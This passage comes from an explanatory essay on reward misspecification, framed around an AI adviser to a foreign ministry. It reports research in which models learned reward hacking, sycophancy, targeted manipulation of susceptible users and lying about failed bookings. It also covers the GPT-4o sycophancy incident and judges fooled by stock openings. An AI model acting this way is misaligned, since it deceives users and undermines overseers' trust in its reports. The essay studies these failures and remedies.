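where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $g$ the correction, which starts at zero. The agent trains on the current reward. A judge then compares its runs with runs of a reference policy and marks the better one in each pair. The algorithm adjusts $g$ to fit the judge's choices, and the cycle repeats.

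Suppose the proxy scores a run with an early lockdown above the reference run, but the judge prefers the reference run. The algorithm could correct this by lowering the reward for the lockdown run or raising it for the reference run. Raising it would also reward any mistakes in the reference run, so the method is designed to favour lowering the lockdown run's reward. It is also designed to avoid changing the reward where the proxy already agrees with the judge. When the researchers removed these two features, training became much less stable and the true reward was lower.

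They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks and on a small gridworld, with three training runs for each. After only two rounds of corrections, it did much better than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. It ended up doing better than the reference policy on all four. The pandemic reference policy imitated real governments' strategies, but the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. In the diabetes task, however, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

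A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, with some random error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that asking human experts for so many would have been too expensive. Each comparison covers two complete runs, which in the diabetes task means two records of 5,760 insulin decisions each, or 20 days at one every five minutes. A foreign ministry would need diplomats who could read two simulated decades of alliance policy and reliably choose the better one. If the diplomats overlooked the same political harm as the proxy, the repair would leave that error in place.

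### Discounting uncertain rewards

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards that look unreliable. The agent keeps several estimates of how good each action is, and several annotators score the same action. When the estimates or the annotators disagree, the algorithm shrinks the reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in gridworlds than with other algorithms, and almost no safety violations even when the annotations contained 10% to 30% random noise. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots, but not on a task like the pandemic one.

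The method assumes that the proxy is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. Random errors and unfamiliar situations may fit this assumption, but a goal missing from the proxy may not. If nobody thought to count the political damage from lockdowns, every annotator could confidently give the same wrong score, and the algorithm would not discount it. The experiments used simulated annotators, but a ministry would need real ones who overlook different things, and they are hard to find among colleagues with the same training.

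The algorithm would also treat political disagreement as unreliability. Exporters and people near an exposed border may score a trade concession very differently because they want different things, even if they all understand it. The algorithm would then give the concession less weight, so the questions people dispute most would have the least influence on the adviser.

### Penalties for losing and for acting

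Designers who worry about reckless advice may add penalties for bad outcomes or drastic action. Wang and Soatto tried this in *MiniHedgemony*, a small, unreviewed student project at Stanford. They simplified Hedgemony, a wargame that the American research organisation RAND developed to help defence planners divide limited resources under uncertainty. In their version, an attacker and a defender move simultaneously for 20 turns, and each learns by playing against earlier copies of the other.

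When the reward was the game's own scoring, later versions of each side consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. On a chess-style rating scale, the attacker rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600 and the defender from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Wang and Soatto then tried one variant with an extra penalty for unfavourable outcomes and another with a penalty for taking actions. Neither variant improved play. The agents often became passive, many games ran out of time, and in some runs both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing.

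The proposed explanation is that the game already rewards players for hedging against risk, so the penalties counted caution twice. This is plausible, but training under the altered rewards never became stable enough to compare strategies properly, so some of the passivity may reflect failed learning. The penalties were also not offset later, unlike the bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be safe. An alliance adviser penalized for every recommendation might similarly learn to recommend nothing, even while an ally was preparing to leave.

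### Who chose the true reward

All these experiments can show whether an agent served an objective that researchers had written down, but not whether that objective was right. In Pan and colleagues' diabetes task, for example, the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, and the proxy was the risk to the patient's health. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall, so it counted as a failure.

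*Correlated Proxies* and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made health the true reward and money the proxy, the reverse of the 2022 experiment. An agent that spent freely to keep the patient healthy would fail in the 2022 experiment and do well in the later ones. Both choices are defensible, since some patients ration insulin because of its price. A foreign ministry that copied the design would also have to choose which goal to treat as the true reward, for instance cheaper imports or a safer border, and people who disagreed about that choice would also disagree about which adviser had failed.

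A reward that researchers treat as true can also fail under optimisation. In another experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, the researchers trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger reward model's score as the true reward. That score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with the best penalty. For the other tasks, the researchers also trained an agent directly on the true reward to see how well it could do. They did not do this for the language model because they had found that, with enough optimisation pressure, the language model could hack the larger reward model too.

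## Advisers rewarded for human approval

A foreign ministry could reward its adviser whenever the minister is satisfied with a recommendation or follows it. The ministry would then not have to choose a proxy for alliance stability or decide how much weight to give alliances relative to trade. But the minister's approval depends on her own beliefs and wishes as well as on the advice, and training will reinforce whatever raises her approval, whether or not it improves the advice.

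### How approval rewards changing the judge

Suppose the reward is 1 when the minister accepts a recommendation and 0 when she rejects it. The adviser can get more reward by giving better advice, but also by recommending what she already intended to do, leaving out the drawbacks, or changing what she believes and whom she trusts so that she accepts later recommendations more readily. Each acceptance gets the same reward however the adviser obtained it, so training strengthens whichever behaviour gets the most acceptances.

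If the minister accepts 60% of honest recommendations, an honest adviser earns an average of 6 points over ten meetings. Another adviser spends the first two meetings persuading her that her more sceptical officials are biased. She accepts only half of its recommendations in those meetings but 80% in the other eight, so it averages 7.4 points. Its advice is no better, and she has stopped listening to people who might have caught its mistakes. An adviser trained to look only one meeting ahead would not do this, because it would lose an average of 0.1 points in the first meeting, but it would still flatter her if flattery worked immediately.

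The minister makes every final decision, but under this reward each refusal also trains the adviser to avoid such advice or present it differently. As the adviser gets better at predicting her refusals, she will less often see anything she would refuse, whether or not the advice has improved.

This can happen even if the adviser never lies and the minister isn't gullible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its user, can mislead even someone who reasons well. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's stated belief. A user who assumes the examples are representative then becomes overconfident.

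For example, suppose the minister thinks it equally likely that tariffs raise employment in 70% of cases or in only 30%. The adviser shows her three real cases in which employment rose. If someone had drawn the cases at random, she should raise her confidence in the 70% figure to 93%. But a long record contains three such cases whichever figure is right, and an adviser that looks for agreement would find them. The cases therefore give her no information about which figure is right, and she should stay at 50%.

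Warning the user that the adviser is sycophantic would help, but probably not enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models an ideally rational user who can become increasingly confident of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. In the model, preventing the chatbot from making things up and telling the user about its sycophancy each reduced this risk. Together they sometimes brought it close to the level for an impartial chatbot, but they did not reliably remove it.

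### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used approval as part of the reward for a model that people were already consulting for advice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

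OpenAI believes that the signal from user ratings, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small change in weights can reverse which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The flattering answer has the higher weighted average once user ratings receive more than a third of the weight.

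OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing the new signal had trained the model to increase. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

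OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A ministry would be unlikely to notice bad alliance advice within three days.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included better use of memory and recent information. OpenAI says that users' memory settings made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

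In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because people have time to find out that the advice was bad. However, it also gives a model more time to benefit from changing what its users believe, as in the example of the ten meetings. A minister who never learns what the rejected option would have achieved could also stay satisfied indefinitely. OpenAI's other main remedy doesn't depend on satisfaction. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behavioural problems even when user metrics look good.

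### Learning to single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied approval as a reward under controlled conditions. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models simulated its users and rated its answers. Training then made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four types.

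| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Appearing to succeed, although the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user's pleasant short-term experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
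| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model almost never showed it in most of the conversations. The booking task is the closest to government advice because the user can't see whether the work succeeded, just as a minister sees a recommendation but not the thousands of simulated quarters behind it.

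Most real people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of simulated user. The background notes implied that some users were easily led and others were independent, and only the easily led ones approved of harmful answers. Even when the easily led users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

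Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. If 2% of conversations are harmful, an auditor who reads 30 at random has a 55% chance of seeing none of them. Training on user ratings often left the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, including when 2% of users were susceptible.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

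The main weakness of these experiments is their simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the ratings in the risky-action task were unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real people of wrong answers. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps but found no significantly greater harm than in conversations of one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a susceptible judge, but not that it will learn to make a judge susceptible over several meetings.

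Paid raters are a somewhat safer source of approval than users, because the model usually has no information about the rater and cannot tailor its answers to one person's weaknesses. An adviser to a single minister doesn't have this protection, because the same person judges its answers every time.

### What agreeable advice does to decisions

Agreeable advice can change people's judgements and intentions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

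The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read about an imaginary conflict and a single reply. Those who read a sycophantic reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends than those who read the comparison reply. But the comparison reply sided with online readers who had judged the person to be in the wrong, so criticism could account for some of the difference.

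Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. In two of the experiments, they rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. A reward based on their ratings would therefore have favoured the chatbots that distorted their judgement.

Telling people whether an AI or a person had written a reply did not protect them, since their belief about this made no significant difference. The sycophantic reply had a stronger effect on participants who thought its source was objective, which is worrying when a government has bought an adviser for its neutrality.

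Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where an online community had voted that the user was in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. Not all of this tendency comes from training on approval, since models also learn from text in which people agree with each other.

These results concern quarrels between friends, colleagues and relatives, and they measure what people said they would do after one exchange. A minister has officials and political opponents who will argue with her, and they may protect her better than her own scepticism does, unless the adviser learns to turn her against them.

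### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Designers can also build an approval score from many people's behaviour. In January 2018 Facebook began ranking News Feed posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points for each response to a post. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) used internal documents to report how many points each type of response earned.

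| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz, up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment could count as significant if it had at least about five different words. A stranger's five-word insult could therefore earn a post 9 points, as many as nine likes counted at full value.

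Facebook based the weights partly on research. Metz reports that it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and from whom. The internal note on this work does not mention asking about the content of posts or comments. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare could earn up to 30 points. Facebook also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. So the weights partly reflected what kept people posting, and Facebook was worried about falling activity. Mark Zuckerberg publicly explained the change as a way to improve users' well-being.

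According to Hagey and Horwitz, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, and people found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

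Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative as a result. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and it changed what parties said to voters as well as the score.

Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’* reports that a Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji from 5 to 1.5, and in 2020 it announced a cut to zero.

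Larger corrections met resistance. In 2020, after a similar change for health and civic posts had reduced false content, staff proposed ending a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. An internal memo quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Facebook wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant judging the change by the same proxy it was supposed to correct.

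Researchers outside the company have had more trouble establishing the effects. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed a sample of their posts. In the year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than earlier trends predicted, and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the share rose because there were fewer posts on other subjects. The study covers what the pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed each user, and elections or other changes to the site could have contributed to the rise.

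In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to shares of local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. They say this may be linked to Facebook's new ranking. One of them told Engadget that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

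The best evidence against a large effect on users comes from three experiments during the 2020 election. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that three months of altered feeds changed what participants saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. These results are a reason to doubt that ranking quickly changes people's opinions. They don't show that the 2018 change was harmless, because the experiments altered only the participants' feeds, and publishers and parties were still writing for everyone else's.

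### Expert checklists as rewards

Developers can also use a reward that doesn't depend on the approval of the person being advised. Experts write a rubric, a checklist with points for each item, and a language model marks each answer against it. The total is the reward. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice, uses rubrics written by 262 physicians. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a model using rubrics for medical and scientific questions, and it did better than one trained on a single overall mark for each answer.

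A rubric written by experts for tariff advice might give 4 points for discussing jobs, 3 for discussing retaliation and 3 for stating how uncertain the forecast is. The reward then doesn't depend on the minister's mood, and she can read the rubric and object to it. But an adviser can earn all 10 points by covering every topic and getting each one wrong. The experts could instead give points for estimating the job losses correctly, but then someone has to know the correct figure. The rubric also gives an adviser no points for mentioning a danger that the experts left out.

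Models trained with rubrics have learned to raise their scores without giving better answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early training runs produced answers that opened by praising the user or the question, or that praised their own quality. The researchers had to add a rubric to penalise these tricks, which they could do only after seeing them.

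The marker can also fail. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model learned to write only a stock opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The language model marking the answers often accepted these openings as correct, and in other tests it accepted a single colon. The marking model was comparing answers with a known solution, which should be easier than judging whether a tariff analysis is sound.

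### Scoring forecasts against events

An adviser has less to gain from flattery when it is scored on whether events happen than when it is scored on human approval. For example, a ministry could ask its adviser for the probability that an ally will leave a treaty within a year, then score the answer when the year ends. The usual formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the adviser reports probability $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't.

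Suppose the adviser's information supports a probability of $q$. Its expected penalty is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The adviser controls only $p$, and the first term is smallest when $p = q$. With $q = 0.7$, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25 and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30. A formula whose expected penalty is lowest only for an honest report is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Many natural formulas aren't strictly proper. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the result, an honest 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting certainty only 0.30, so training would teach the adviser to exaggerate its confidence.

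Training on this kind of score can work. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on about 110,000 forecasting questions. The average of seven of its forecasts per question had a Brier score of 0.193, which is about as good as that of OpenAI's much larger o1 model and better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

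The Brier score doesn't measure how desirable an outcome is. An adviser that forecasts a 90% chance that an alliance will collapse gets a penalty of 0.01 if it does, and the same penalty if it forecasts a 90% chance of survival and the alliance survives. The minister still has to decide how much she wants the alliance to survive and what she would give up for it.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that this separation is often an advantage. Suppose a government must decide whether to stockpile a mineral in case an ally stops supplying it. If a needless stockpile costs 1 and being caught without one costs 4, the government should buy when the probability of a cut-off is at least

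$$\frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2$$

A new government that puts the costs at 2 and 3 should buy only once the probability reaches 0.4. With a forecast of 0.3, the first government buys and the new one waits, and neither has to retrain the adviser.

The alternative is to build the costs into training by penalising missed cut-offs more heavily than false alarms. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way learns to distinguish less finely between cases, and no later adjustment can restore what it didn't learn. But he adds that an adviser with the costs built in may lead to better decisions if officials find probabilities too laborious to use properly.

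Forecast scoring becomes less reliable when the minister acts on the forecasts. Suppose the adviser estimates the chance that each of two trade deals will succeed, and she signs the one with the higher estimate. The true chances are 60% for the first deal and 10% for the second. If the adviser reports both honestly, she signs the first deal and its expected penalty is 0.24. If it reports 5% for the first deal, she signs the second, and its expected penalty falls to 0.09 because the second deal's outcome is easier to predict. The adviser is not penalized for the false forecast, since nobody finds out how the first deal would have gone.

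Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues showed how to restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and increasing the penalty when an unlikely option is chosen. A shop could choose discounts this way, but a government could hardly sign a bad treaty at random. A ministry can avoid the problem by training the adviser only on past events, or on events that the advice cannot influence, though these may not include the decisions the ministry most needs help with.

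## Learning the reward from the people it should serve

Scoring an adviser's forecasts can train it to predict what a treaty will do, but someone still has to decide how good each result would be. Before training, designers can ask the public or its representatives to compare possible outcomes, then use their answers to decide which indicators enter the reward and how much each one counts. Because these people aren't rating the adviser's advice, it can't earn reward by flattering them.

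### From choices to weights

Few people could say what weight alliance stability should have, but most can say which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

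If the rewards are equal, people choose each outcome half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the better outcome 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

Suppose the reward subtracts $u$ for each percentage point of unemployment and $d$ for each serious dispute with an ally. Researchers first ask people to choose between two outcomes that differ only in unemployment, 5% or 6%. If 73% choose 5%, then $u = 1$. The researchers then offer 6% unemployment with one dispute, or 5% with five disputes. If 73% accept the extra point of unemployment to avoid four disputes, then $4d - u = 1$, so $d = 0.5$. Avoiding two disputes is therefore worth one point of unemployment. Real answers don't fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

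The model treats disagreement between people as if each person were undecided. If exporters always choose one outcome and an equal number of people near an exposed border always choose the other, the fitted reward will rate the outcomes as equally good, although nobody thinks they are. Designers can avoid this by fitting a separate reward for each group, but then they have to decide how to combine the rewards.

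People may also choose in ways the preference model doesn't describe, which can lead to a poor reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in ways that fit the model better. This might make the weights more accurate, but a ministry that coaches its respondents could also steer them towards the answers it wants.

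### A written reward as evidence

Officials who write a reward by hand also reveal something about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written reward as evidence of the designer's aims instead of as their definition. They assume that the designer had certain situations in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in them:

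$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of written weights and $w^*$ is the list of weights that express what the designer really wants. $\tilde\phi$ contains the average indicator totals that an agent produces in those situations when it follows the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$ given the written reward. Calculating this exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so the researchers used approximations.

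Any weight that made no difference in the situations considered stays uncertain. Suppose officials test a trade reward only on deals with friendly countries, and the reward counts economic gain but gives no weight to dependence on a rival. A weight of −5, 0 or +5 on dependence would have led to the same behaviour in the tests, so all three remain equally likely. The adviser must later choose between deal P, which gains 2 and adds one unit of dependence, and deal Q, which gains 1 and adds none.

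The average of the three weights is 0, so an adviser that maximises the average reward picks P, the same deal it would pick if it took the written reward literally. Uncertainty changes the advice only if the adviser is also cautious. If it judges each deal by its lowest score under the three weights, P scores −3 and Q scores 1, so it picks Q. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good.

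The cautious choice also depends on which level of dependence counts as zero. If the designers set zero at the level under P, P scores 2 whatever the weight, while Q could score as low as −4, so the adviser picks P. The researchers compared several reference points and got the best results with average behaviour in the training situations. For a ministry, this reference point would favour deals similar to those its officials had already tested.

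They tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The written reward favoured dirt paths over grass and left out lava, because the training map had none. The test map was 5% lava. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

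The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, some at random, so the experiment doesn't show what mistakes real designers make. The method also assumes that the true reward is, at least approximately, among the candidates. If no indicator can represent a harm, even indirectly, the method doesn't make the adviser cautious about it.

Later methods take more input from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them into one that should work in all of them. Officials could write one reward for ordinary years, one for recessions and one for a border crisis. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare candidate rewards, and selects the comparisons that should reveal the most about the true reward.

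### Comparing imagined outcomes

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired faulty proxies, they had to train an agent before each round of comparisons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that builds the reward without simulator runs.

EARS starts with a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe. It then builds the reward as follows:

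1. A language model plays a stakeholder, and another copy plays a facilitator. They discuss what different people might want, discard anything that the agent's observations can't measure, and write a small program to calculate each remaining indicator.
2. The stakeholder model estimates a plausible range for each indicator. In the pandemic task, an indicator that runs from 0 to 1 each day can total between 0 and 192 over the 192 days.
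3. The method invents outcomes by drawing a random total for each indicator from its range. It looks for a pair whose ranking is still in doubt, and considers only pairs that differ in at most two indicators, to make them easier to compare.
4. A person, a language model or a known formula picks the better outcome. The method adds the answer to its data and selects the next pair.
5. After 1,000 or 2,000 answers, it fits a weight for each indicator, and the weighted sum becomes the reward.

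A typical question in the pandemic task might be whether a long, strict lockdown with few critically ill people is better than looser rules with more critically ill people.

The researchers tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, with two true rewards for each, and compared it with asking a language model to write the reward directly. For the scores in the table, a language model with a very detailed description of the true reward either wrote the reward or answered the comparisons for EARS. A score of 1 means the resulting reward ranks 500 simulated runs in the same order as the true reward, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Each score is an average over three repetitions.

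| True reward | Language model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a political cost for tightening rules too early | Near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without the political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly the patient's health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly the cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, combining speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

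EARS helped most on the insulin task that puts health first. This was still true when the description was one a careful person might plausibly write, with EARS scoring 0.85 against 0.27 without it. With that description, however, EARS scored about 0 on the combined traffic reward, below the 0.27 from writing the reward directly.

The pandemic reward with a political cost is closest to government advice, and agreement on it stayed below 0.5 with either description. It includes a trade-off that would be hard to guess. The penalty for tightening the rules by one stage when nobody is infected is 10 points, the same as for 100 days at the strictest stage. The detailed description included the size of this penalty but not the infection rate below which it applies. The more realistic description contained only the advice to be "very hesitant" to tighten rules when infections are low, and a minister's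 instructions to an adviser would probably be about as vague.

EARS did better on this reward, scoring 0.73, when the true formula was used to answer 2,000 comparisons with some random error. This score is probably too favourable. The formula could not score imagined outcomes directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of 500 simulated runs, then evaluated EARS on the same runs. The results in the table don't have this problem.

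The choice of indicators mattered. When EARS compared outcomes using the raw observations instead of the indicators from the simulated conversation, its scores on the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. A ministry might therefore learn more by first working out which few statistics matter than by asking people to compare a hundred.

Language models, rather than people, played the stakeholder and the facilitator in all of these experiments, and wrote the descriptions from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes, some of which may be impossible. The method draws each total separately, so a question could describe a year with overflowing hospitals and hardly any infections. A minister would also need nearly 17 hours to answer 2,000 questions at 30 seconds each. A hundred citizens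 could answer 20 each, but the fitted weights would then not show their disagreements.

The researchers also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, because it would have cost too much. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) shows that this step matters because an agent that learns alongside a reward can behave well even when a new agent trained from scratch on the same reward does not. A reward that ranks 500 existing runs correctly could similarly fail once an adviser finds a kind of run not among them.

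Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can contribute more than a simulated stakeholder's script. In Rani, Booth and Sreedharan's *Goals vs. Rewards*, participants preferred to state a goal, but non-experts were as good at writing and interpreting reward functions as at using goals. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* used a language model to help each participant think through what they wanted while they criticised an agent's behaviour. A second language model then used the conversation to judge new behaviour for that person. In studies with 30 participants, its judgements were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation. This suggests that people work out some of their preferences while answering, so a quick survey may miss those preferences.

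### Votes as a reward

People can also judge a government policy after living under it, at least in a game. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to design a redistribution rule that players would vote for.

Four players each received coins in every round and chose how many to invest in a common fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. If the fund is shared equally, each player earns more by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what the others invest.

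The table compares three standard rules when the richest player invests 5 of 10 coins and the others each invest both of their coins. The fund then grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The last column gives the share of votes that the agent's rule won against each standard rule in the experiments, across all starting distributions.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the agent's rule |
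|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66% |
| In proportion to coins invested | 8.0 | 3.2 | 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins invested | 2.5 | 5.0 | 55% |

Training on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they invested and voted. The agent's reward was the number of votes from these virtual players. The researchers then tested its rule on new people, added their behaviour to the data, and repeated the process.

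In the final experiments, people played ten rounds under the agent's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a last set of paid rounds. The chance of getting a rule equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The votes are better evidence than a thumbs-up for a persuasive answer, because players had experienced both rules and had money at stake.

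The agent's rule paid people mainly according to the fraction of their coins that they invested, which helped players who started with few. It gave almost nothing to anyone who invested less than about half. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the rule won only 47% of the votes against the third rule in the table, but the difference from half could be due to chance.

Training on real behaviour seems to have mattered. Another agent trained with virtual players who maximised only their own earnings. When the starting amounts were unequal, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players, so the richest player stopped investing and everyone lost out. In a direct comparison, 57% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of the work, describes the same tension between a poorer majority that dislikes inequality and a richer player who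 needs a reason to invest.

The researchers also paid 61 former players £2 per vote to act as referees and divide the fund themselves. Of the 244 people who played under both the referees and the agent's rule, 63% preferred the agent's rule. The referees had only about an hour's training, so this is weak evidence of how the rule would compare with one from experienced officials.

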